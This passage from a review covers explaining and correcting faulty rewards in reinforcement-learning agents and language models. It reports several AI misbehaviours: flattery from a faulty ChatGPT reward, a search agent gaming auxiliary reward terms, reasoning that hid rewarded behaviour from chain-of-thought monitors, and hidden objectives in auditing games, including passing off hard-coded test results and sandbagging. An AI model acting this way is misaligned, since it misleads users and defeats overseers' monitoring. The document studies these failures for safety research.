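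Sepsis takes far longer to learn, so an engineer could read that a simulated patient left intensive care on vasopressors and see nothing wrong. A doctor would object immediately but probably wouldn't trace the problem to the way the records had been cut off. Ji and colleagues' team had both kinds of knowledge. The HIV researchers who used PolicyExplainer spotted an unusual state but did not pursue it, whereas the engineers who measured each reward component's influence could correct the agents they had built.

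These methods work best on statements that are true or false. Our delivery robot might correctly predict that it will brush past eight people at the bus stop and arrive 20 seconds earlier. A reviewer who checked each step of its plan would find no error, because the fault is that the robot gives too little weight to crowding people. A CheckList rule would catch this only if someone wrote that the robot should never plan to pass within half a metre of a person in a queue. A dispatcher could supply that rule, but it describes what the robot ought to value, and no record or rulebook can confirm it.

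## Can people check and correct the reward function itself?

A dispatcher who says that the robot should stay half a metre away from people in a queue is describing part of its reward function, so designers could show the dispatcher the reward itself instead of the behaviour it leads to. This matters most when nobody wrote the reward by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the reward from demonstrations of the task. In preference learning, it uses people's judgements about which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions from all or part of a run) is better. Either method can produce a reward that fits every example and is still wrong.

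### Many rewards fit the same examples

Suppose the designers learn the robot's reward for deliveries from recordings of human couriers. Let a be 1 when the courier stops at the right address and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when the courier stops under a blue awning:

$$R = w_a\,a + w_b\,b$$

If the right door is always the only one with a blue awning, a and b are always equal, and only the sum of the two weights can be learned from the recordings. Weights of 10 and 0 fit the recordings as well as 0 and 10, but with the second pair the robot earns full reward for delivering to the café. In the earlier example, the robot followed awnings even though its reward was correct, so the fault was in its policy. With the second pair of weights, the reward itself is wrong, so practising on streets with cafés would only make the robot better at going to them.

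*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives a similar example. A car learns from recordings in which the driver stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs, but no dog appears alone. At least four reward functions fit the recordings, and they differ in what else the car should stop for.

| The reward favours stopping for | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
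|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stop | Stop | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stop | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stop | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| Any object | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |

More recordings from the same streets may not make a learned reward function more accurate. In simulated tasks, Mahmud and colleagues increased the number of training trajectories from 2 to 2,048. Rewards learned as a weighted sum stopped getting better at ranking new trajectories after 128 training trajectories, and those learned as a neural network stopped improving after 1,024.

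People's feedback can also reflect mistaken beliefs. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked 211 people to help plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. Everyone had the same goal, but their beliefs about the ground changed their feedback, whether they were comparing routes, correcting them or placing obstacles to make the elf replan. A program that assumed everyone knew the true conditions could conclude that the cautious participants liked long routes. Similarly, a dispatcher who wrongly thinks our robot can't climb kerbs might teach it to avoid them. The dispatcher might eventually discover the mistake, but the study's participants couldn't, because they never saw the elf move.

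### Lists, examples and groups of features

The simplest way to explain a reward is to list its features and weights. Designers can also show behaviour that earns a high reward and let people infer what the reward favours, or group related features under a broader label, called an abstraction.

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many types of explanations for rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher mental workload. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information also increased workload. Abstractions were the next most effective. For complex rewards, people who saw abstractions reported less workload and rated the explanations more highly.

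Knowing the weights is only part of understanding a reward. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's. She found that they captured two things: whether the person has the right features and weights, and whether the person expects the right behaviour. A dispatcher could know the crowding weight exactly and still not expect the robot to push through a queue of eight. The tests with Hungry Thirsty showed that experts have this problem too.

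Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents they worked with. Her experiments again showed a trade-off between giving people complete information and keeping their workload low. Abstractions were a promising compromise if they suited the task and the user. People gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents, perhaps because each agent's plan was simpler.

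Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated abstractions automatically. If X stands for the features, Y for the reward and Z for the group that a person sees, their method looks for groups that maximise

$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

The first term is how much the group tells us about the reward, and the second is how much detail the group keeps about the features, both measured in bits. A larger β produces fewer, broader groups that combine features with similar rewards.

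Suppose our robot's reward is 0 per second on empty pavement, −1 in a bus-stop queue, −8 at a school gate and −9 in a market, and that all four places are equally common. Identifying the place takes two bits. If we group the pavement with the queue (average −0.5) and the school with the market (average −8.5), identifying the group takes only one bit, and each place's reward differs from its group's average by only 0.5. The grouping could expose a fault, because a dispatcher might ask why a queue is treated almost the same as empty pavement. But if the queue's reward were −7 when it should be −9, the queue would probably be grouped with the school and the market, and nobody would notice the error.

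Sanneman and colleagues tested such groups on people in two tasks, one about moving around a grid and one about collecting coloured samples. More detailed groups were associated with higher workload in both tasks, and less accurate groups were associated with a poorer understanding of the features. In the grid task, people with less accurate groups were also worse at judging what the agent should do. The researchers did not find this link in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to display clearly.

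### Comparing two trajectories and their rewards

A reward learned by a neural network can't be summarised as a short list of weights. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, 2024) explains such a reward with pairs of trajectories that start in the same state. One trajectory shows what the agent did and the other shows an alternative, each with its average reward per state. In the paper's example, a car gets an average of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, so a user might guess that the reward discourages swerving.

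To find a good pair, their algorithm tries every state in a recorded run as a starting point and searches through possible sequences of actions. It gives each pair a score based on six criteria:

- The two trajectories should earn clearly different rewards.
- They should otherwise be similar.
- They should be short.
- They should start at a moment when the agent strongly prefers some actions to others.
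- The alternative should be something that an agent trained on this reward might do.
- The pair should differ from those the user has already seen.

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations of rescuing people from a burning building on a grid. They trained a neural network, standing in for the human user, on 800 pairs and had it predict the rewards of new trajectories. The correlation between its predictions and the real rewards was at most 0.60, which was much better than with randomly generated pairs but left much of the reward unexplained. The researchers note that the reward was noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike. They tested one reward in one environment, and no person would study 800 pairs, so it is unclear how much a human user would learn.

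A large difference in reward was the most useful criterion for the network, so the search could miss our bus stop, as HIGHLIGHTS could. The best algorithm's pairs also averaged less than three steps, too short to show a robot driving in a circle.

### Correcting a reward by correcting its explanation

Mahmud and colleagues use explanations to change the reward as well as to check it. Their system, REVEALE, works as follows:

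1. It uses ranked trajectories to calculate how probable each possible reward function is, and selects the most probable one.
2. A tester picks a familiar state from the recordings and asks for an explanation of its reward.
3. The system gives the reward for that state and a score for how much each feature contributed.
4. If the tester rejects the explanation, the system shows one from another reward function that fits the data, and the tester chooses the better of the two. A tester who knows the right scores can supply them instead.
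5. The system rules out reward functions that conflict with the answers, and repeats the process until the tester approves every explanation.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, illustrates this with the car that has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs. The combination of pedestrian and dogs scores 0.5, the pedestrian alone 0.25, the dogs alone 0.15 and other objects 0.1. A tester who wants the car to stop for any dog can see that dogs count for too little on their own, even though the picture shows a pedestrian with dogs. Similarly, a dispatcher could ask about an ordinary delivery and learn that the address contributes 0 points and the awning 10, without first having to imagine a café with a blue awning.

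In theory, this takes few answers. If the reward is a weighted sum, each choice between two explanations halves the range of possible rewards on average, so the number of choices needed to rule out x% of them is

$$k=\log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

Ruling out 99% would take about seven choices. But the proof assumes that the explanations vary at random, which may not be true in practice. The experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

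The corrected rewards worked well in five simulated tasks. One was a game similar to CoinRun, whose coins and enemies had fixed colours during training but could have different ones in the test. Agents trained on the uncorrected reward scored 0 on average. Agents trained on a reward corrected through choices between explanations scored 29.11, close to the 29.34 possible with the true reward.

The type of explanation mattered, however. In the task with the dogs, agents lost an average of 15.6 points when trained on rewards corrected with saliency maps, 4.19 with uncorrected rewards, and 2.00 with the true reward. The maps correctly marked dogs as important, but they did not show whether the car should avoid dogs or seek them out.

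A computer generated all the feedback in these experiments, and Mahmud and colleagues report no study with people. Their results show that correct answers can repair a reward, but not whether a dispatcher would give correct answers 64 times. As with reward bars, a feature the designers forgot, such as the parcel's condition, would be missing from every explanation.

### Turning a complaint into a penalty

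Many people would find it easier to object to something the robot did than to judge a set of scores. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called ITERS that turns such objections into a penalty. After the agent has trained for a while, the system shows the user the agent's ten highest-scoring runs. These runs are a good place to look for reward hacking, because a robot that collects reward by driving in circles would get some of its highest scores that way.

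The user marks the part of a run that they dislike and gives a reason, which can be a feature (such as speed), a series of actions or a simple rule. The system makes 10,000 variations of the marked part, keeping whatever the reason mentions and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these variations to predict m, the number of times the user has marked behaviour like the agent's most recent steps. In the next round of training, the agent's reward is

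$$r_t=r^{\text{original}}_t-\lambda\,m_t$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the user keeps marking the same behaviour, the penalty for it grows.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a term missing from the reward. The last column shows the average number of segments the user had to mark at the best value of λ.

| Task | Missing from the reward | Behaviour marked | Reason given | Segments marked |
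|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a grid | A penalty for turning | Turning four times on the spot | The four actions | 3 |
| Driving on a highway | A penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | The car's sideways position | 123.33 |
| Managing a shop's stock | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | A rule that counts orders | 4.34 |

In all three tasks, the agents ended up behaving much like agents trained on the true reward. The driving task needed far more feedback because a car can change lanes too often in many different ways.

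The "users" were programs that recognised the bad behaviour perfectly and always gave the right reason. A real dispatcher might say that the robot was too close to people when the actual problem was the kerb that breaks parcels, and the system would then generate 10,000 variations of the wrong reason. The results also depended on λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 were too weak to reduce the lane changes, and only 2 worked. On the grid, 0.2 was slower than 0.1, perhaps because a strong penalty also discouraged good actions. The researchers chose λ by hand and measured the results against the true reward, which real designers would not have.

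Unlike the users' repairs to the Super Mario agent, this penalty becomes part of the reward during training. If a dispatcher flagged the robot for crowding people at a bus stop, the penalty could therefore apply outside a theatre too. But as with those repairs, the designers might never find out that the crowding weight was too low.

### Asking for the missing demonstration

Users can mark a fault only if they see it, and a gap in what the robot has learned may not show until the robot reaches a new street. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people could teach an agent faster if they knew where its understanding of their reward had gaps. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method that looks for these gaps and tells the user about them (unrelated to ASQ-IT, the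 tool for finding clips).

In one example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and guides it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot infer whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to think about it.

The method uses this variation as evidence. Suppose a courier steers our delivery robot on five trips and passes people at 0.4, 1.5, 0.6, 2.0 and 1.0 metres, but always stays 0.5 or 0.6 metres from the kerb. The variance, a measure of spread, is 0.43 for the distance to people and only 0.003 for the distance to the kerb. To determine whether 0.43 is unusually high, the method compares it with simulated trips in which the robot did or did not try to control that distance. It then infers which set of features the courier most probably neglected. A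 language model first removes features irrelevant to the task, since these would vary widely too.

The robot names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. To learn from both sets of demonstrations, the method assumes that a person produces a trajectory τ with probability

$$P(\tau)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here φ measures a feature over the whole trajectory, θ is its weight in the reward, and β is how carefully the person attended to that feature. If β is zero, the weight has no effect on the probability, so the demonstrations contain no information about it. The method therefore gives the neglected feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. With simulated demonstrators, it generally recovered the true reward from fewer extra demonstrations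 than methods that queried random features.

Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Participants knew that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and avoid both people and electronics. The original demonstrations neglected the distance to a person in one task and to a laptop in the other. Each participant gave three new demonstrations per task after each of three kinds of request:

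- In the unguided version, the robot only asked for a demonstration.
- In the second version, the robot first showed how it would carry the mug.
- In the version with an explanation, the robot said which feature it was uncertain about.

The researchers added the new demonstrations to the original ones, learned a reward from the combined set, and measured how well the trajectories favoured by this learned reward scored on the true reward. Scores are normalised, so a change of 0.01 is 1% of the range between the worst and best test trajectories.

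| Request | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| With an explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation led to significantly better rewards than either alternative (p < 0.001), though the gain was only about 2% of the range. With the other requests, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some participants liked watching the robot because it gave them a specific movement to correct, but they often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn.

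The explanation itself may not have produced the gain. The learning step gave special weight to the new demonstrations only when the robot had named a feature. Without this weighting, the result with explanations was −0.017, about the same as for the other requests. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three kinds of request, the one with an explanation still had the best result, but the differences were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot has no information about what the person was focusing on. That is reasonable, but a study of 12 people is too small to show whether naming the feature adds much once the robot uses this weighting.

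The researchers also chose the feature for each explanation in advance, so it was always the right one. In real use, the method would sometimes pick the wrong feature. The explanation would then lead the person to focus on that feature unnecessarily, and the weighting would make the robot learn most about it from the resulting demonstrations.

People could misunderstand even a correct name. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the mug as far away as possible, while others brought it closer than before to show a safe working distance. A courier who heard that our robot was uncertain about its distance to people might likewise make a wide detour or show how closely it may pass. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the name, and asking whether the feature matters before requesting more demonstrations.

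The method could also miss a gap completely. If couriers recorded all their trips at night on empty streets, the distance to people would hardly vary, and the robot could wrongly infer that the couriers had carefully controlled that distance.

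## What changes when the agent is a language model?

To find out why the delivery robot did something, people needed a tool to turn its numbers into something readable. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text, and many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. A layperson can read all of it. Companies also train language models by reinforcement learning, and the rewards go wrong in familiar ways.

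### Faults in the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this training works. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The automatic tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI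 relied on the test results and user feedback and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. Laypeople's judgement was part of the problem, since their ratings went into the faulty reward and their approval helped the update pass its tests.

Another fault, much easier to see, was that ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins. Some users noticed, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. To find the cause, OpenAI used a coding agent to compare training answers that contained these words with answers that did not. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* traces the signal to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses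 but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

OpenAI removed the signal, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5. Anyone could spot this fault by reading the model's answers, but finding its cause required access to the training answers and their scores.

### When good behaviour pays better than a right answer

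Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a more detailed account of a faulty reward. The agent was a small language model that answered questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

$$R = F + w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_m\,m$$

F measures how well the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and g measures how much the retrieved passages support it. The other terms are penalties for the number of searches (c), repeated searches (d) and malformed commands (m).

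At training step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of test questions correctly. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its test accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. It had learned to collect points for searching tidily and quoting its sources, which it could earn whether or not its answer was right. When training later collapsed, Verma suspected the limit on answer length and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

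Suppose, for example, that one agent gets 27% of answers right and receives 0.10 per question from the other four terms, while another gets 20% right and receives 0.30. The terms add up to 0.37 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so training favours the less accurate agent.

Verma's solution was to multiply the other terms by a gate that stays shut when the answer is wrong:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\big(w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_m\,m\big), \qquad \sigma(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

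A wrong answer has an F of 0, which makes the whole reward 0, while for a perfect answer the gate keeps 73% of the other terms. If every answer in the example is either right or wrong, the more accurate agent now scores 0.29 and the other 0.24. A gate would let the delivery robot earn points for saving energy only when it delivered the parcel, so it would gain nothing by staying in the depot.

Verma argues that changing the weights would only have replaced one loophole with another. In the example, cutting the weights on the other terms to a third would also favour the accurate agent, but it would leave much less reason to search well. But the gate cancels the penalties when an answer is wrong, so an agent that is going to be wrong anyway has no reason to avoid wasteful searches. Verma also warns that an agent that is almost never right would receive almost no reward and have little to learn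 from.

The evidence for the gate is incomplete. A run without it did not fail but performed worse. Of the runs meant to measure each term's contribution, one ran out of memory, Verma paused another, and a third had not started. Some early accuracy scores came from only about 36 questions per dataset and could be off by 16 percentage points in either direction, so the exact size of a drop is hard to trust.

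Nobody needed an explanation to detect this fault, because the test questions had known answers. Many tasks people give language models have no answer key, and for those it would be useful if the model's reasoning revealed what it had learned from its reward.

### Does the written reasoning reveal a faulty reward?

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with pairs of models. They trained one model in each pair on a reward that matched the task and the other on a reward for something else. In one task, for example, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty reward was given only for answers that exceeded it. They used three tasks and three language models. A separate model, the monitor, then read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task.

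The models with faulty rewards produced the behaviour those rewards favoured in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of these answers. The models' reasoning was mostly about the task in the instructions, even when their answers went against it. It is as if our robot logged that it was giving pedestrians plenty of room while it pushed through the queue. The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing in training encouraged the model to describe the behaviour being rewarded.

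Anyone who read the answers could still have seen the fault in some of them, which were three times as long as the limit. A better monitor helped only when the reasoning contained some clue to the answer, such as a long list of topics to cover.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They gave a language model sample answers from different stages of training, along with their scores, and asked it to describe what the reward favored. From eight descriptions, they kept the one that most improved an untrained model's score, then repeated the training with it in half of the prompts. The new models' reasoning often mentioned the real reward, and the monitor caught 85% of the bad answers. However, the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with correct rewards, especially in a task that involved comparing two texts.

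The descriptions could be useful in themselves. According to one description from the comparison task, the reward favoured text by Google's Gemini model regardless of quality. A layperson could object to that without reading any reasoning. Yan and Hewitt did not test the descriptions on people.

### Do people understand the reasoning they read?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning affect a later one. They took the reasoning that two models had written for 15 simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and checked whether a later sentence changed when the model wrote it again. Then they showed 80 people a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change that sentence if removed.

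People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and experience with AI made no difference. Even when at least half the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gave that distance, but the right choice was a different sentence, which stated that the model would go step by step.

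That example also shows how narrow the test is. Without the remark, the model started its next sentence differently, but it might well have reached the same answer. A reader who cannot predict such changes could still notice that the model's reasoning does not follow the instructions. But the study shows that people should be careful about saying which sentence led a model to its conclusion, much as Atrey and colleagues found with stories about saliency maps.

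Researchers disagree about language models' explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, partly because models may tell users what they want to hear. A model can also explain the same answer differently on another run. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested such explanations on other language models rather than on people. It found that they helped those models predict what a model would do, and that the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In the 28-person study described earlier, such explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

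### Searching for an objective that someone planted

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden objective or habit into a model, and teams who do not know what it is try to find it. This is closer to debugging than predicting a model's next answer is, because the team must work out what is wrong without a list of options. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, and that in another game, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

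People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with a language model agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off hard-coded test results as a complete solution. The models usually did not admit to the behaviour when asked. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had another tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right.

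| What the agent could use | Found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue plain text | about 35% |
| The same, with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and records of an earlier automatic audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers judged their output alone, but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, the agent often neglected useful tools. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, some tools distracted the agent. The change meant to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. Third, the agent sometimes had the right evidence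 but did not understand it. For the model that hard-coded test results, one tool's output pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The results also depended on how the researchers had created the behaviour. With the hardest group of models, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the tools. But a designer with reward bars or saliency maps could fail in the same three ways, so the quality of an explanation isn't enough to predict whether it will help. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap between quality and usefulness as a warning for its own planned tests of explanations.

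### Reading the model's internals or just asking it

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools that read a model's internals add anything to what a person could learn by prompting it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and the rest had no training in explanation.

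One language model saw ten decisions, sometimes with one other source of information, and had to work out the rule behind them. A second language model used the inferred rule to predict decisions in new cases. The table shows how often those predictions were right.

| Information about the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
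| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best method based on gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Four other methods that read internals | 73–75% | 71–74% | 75–76% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were correct, and was slightly worse than having no explanation when they were wrong. An investigator of a real model would not know which situation they were in. Gradient-based methods, which are closely related to saliency maps and measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact, helped in all three situations. The other methods mostly detected which facts were in the prompt and what their values were, whether or not the decision depended on them.

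Even the best method improved predictions by only four to six percentage points, but it helped much more with identifying the relevant facts. For models with no training in explanation, it raised the score for naming those facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. Someone can know that a decision depends on a car's price without knowing the price at which the decision changes. A designer looking for a false cue, like our robot's blue awnings, may need to know only which facts the decision depends on. The models were small and the rules artificial, and Zhong and colleagues expect real audits to be harder.

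### What can people without specialist training find?

There is little evidence on whether explanations help laypeople find a faulty reward when the agent is a language model. *AuditBench* and *Pando* used language models as investigators, and Yan and Hewitt used one as a monitor. In *ReTrace* (2025), people read a model's reasoning with the help of diagrams, but the questions were about comprehension and trust, such as what the model's strategy was and whether its answer was correct. None of these studies asked laypeople to look for a faulty reward.

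In the closest work, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another. The reward included 1 point for each territory of a certain kind the model gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases. The model began to send the same message repeatedly and to write duplicate diary entries, although diary entries earned nothing.

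The repetition is obvious to anyone reading the right page, but the training runs produced 6,400 game records, each long enough to fill a book. First, the researchers used language models to summarise the games and suggest how play had changed during training. Second, they labelled passages of the text using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into features people can often recognise. They then looked for labels that became more or less common and grouped related ones. The second method led them to the duplicate messages.

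Three developers of the Diplomacy software, who had no experience with such tools, rated the suggestions. They found 90% of those from summaries helpful, 85% of those from grouped labels and 63% of those from single labels. The researchers then showed 32 volunteers pairs of short excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with and without a suggestion. Seven of the 12 suggestions from grouped labels raised accuracy, but only one of the six from summaries did. The best suggestion raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about the use of foreign languages lowered it by 28.

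The kind of suggestion the developers liked best therefore helped the volunteers least. The excerpts may have been too short to show the long-term patterns the summaries described. The individual figures are also rough, with about 15 responses per suggestion. The volunteers had to date an excerpt, not judge whether the model was playing as it should. The researchers found the duplicate messages and diary entries themselves, and they already knew that messages increased the reward.

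## Which explanations help most when they are tested against each other?

The Diplomacy developers gave their highest ratings to the suggestions that helped the volunteers least, so which explanation looks best can depend on what researchers measure. It also depends on what they compare it with. Most studies so far have tested one tool against no explanation or an older tool, and each used its own agents and questions. We therefore can't tell from their results whether reward bars or a saliency map would be better for finding a fault in the delivery robot. To find out, researchers have to test several kinds of explanation on the same task.

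### What can researchers measure?

The table shows five ways to judge an explanation, with our robot as the example.

| Measure | How to test it on the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask a dispatcher whether the explanation was clear and useful |
| Fidelity | Count how often a readable copy of the policy chooses the same action as the robot |
| Predicting the next action | Ask the dispatcher which way the robot will go at the bus stop |
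| Identifying the goal | Ask which of several reward functions the robot learned from |
| Repair | Have someone correct the robot, then measure how well it performs |

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, calls its explanations highly effective because participants agreed, among other things, that the explanations had helped them understand the agents' behavior. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works. The ratings can also change with the wording of the questions and who answers them. Gyevnar and Towers would still collect them, but alongside a test of what people can do.

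Measuring fidelity doesn't involve people, so a decision tree with 10,000 branches could get a perfect score by matching all the robot's actions and still be useless to a dispatcher.

Predictions of the next action are easy to score, but some are also easy to guess. For example, a robot on an empty pavement will probably keep going. An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so predicting one of them shows little about what that goal is. This test also can't be used with explanations that mention the next action, because they would give away the answer.

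Researchers test whether people can identify an agent's goal by training several agents in the same environment with different rewards, then asking people which reward a particular agent had. This is closer to looking for a faulty reward, but it requires training a separate agent for every goal. Gyevnar and Towers also consider asking about intermediate goals, such as reaching the next crossing, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true intermediate goal. Another option is to ask what change to the situation would make the agent act differently, although a counterfactual explanation would often contain the answer. The time people take is easy to record, but it varies for many reasons besides the explanation.

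### Can people tell which reward an agent learned from?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the test of goals into practice with 100 people from North America and the UK. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards:

- The first agent earned 1 point for each dot it ate.
- The second earned 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost it ate while the ghost was blue.
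- The third earned half a point for every step it survived.
- The fourth lost half a point for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

Each question presented an explanation of one agent's behaviour at one moment in the game, and participants chose the agent's goal from the four. They answered four questions with each of these explanations:

- a video clip of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training
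- a chart and a short text about the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map

The table gives the results. "Confident" covers answers that people marked as confident or very confident.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of similar behaviour | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
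| Predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the clips clearly helped. With clips, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right. With each of the other explanations, between five and nine people did. If everyone had guessed, with a 25% chance of getting each answer right, about five would have done so.

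The 34.9% for predicted rewards comes largely from one goal. The agent trained to lose lives could only lose reward, while the other three could only gain it. People could therefore recognise that agent from the minus sign, and they were right about it 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. If the researchers had instead given that agent a point for each lost life, it might have learned much the same behaviour, but its chart would have had no minus sign.

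Descriptions of the next action also seemed to help people identify one goal, survival, but participants may simply have preferred to believe that an agent was trying to stay alive. They chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, more often than any other goal. When survival was the goal, they identified it 46.5% of the time, but someone who chose it as often at random would have been right 36% of the time.

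The saliency maps misled people. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, people most often thought the agent trained to die was eating dots. They had to guess which goal would make the marked objects important, and their guesses evidently did not match the network.

Even with the clips, fewer than half of the answers about the agent trained to die were correct. Of 100 answers, 45 were right, 28 said that it was after energy pills and ghosts, and 21 said that it was trying to survive. An accidental minus sign in a reward function could produce an agent like this. A designer who thought it was trying to survive might train it more, which would make it better at dying.

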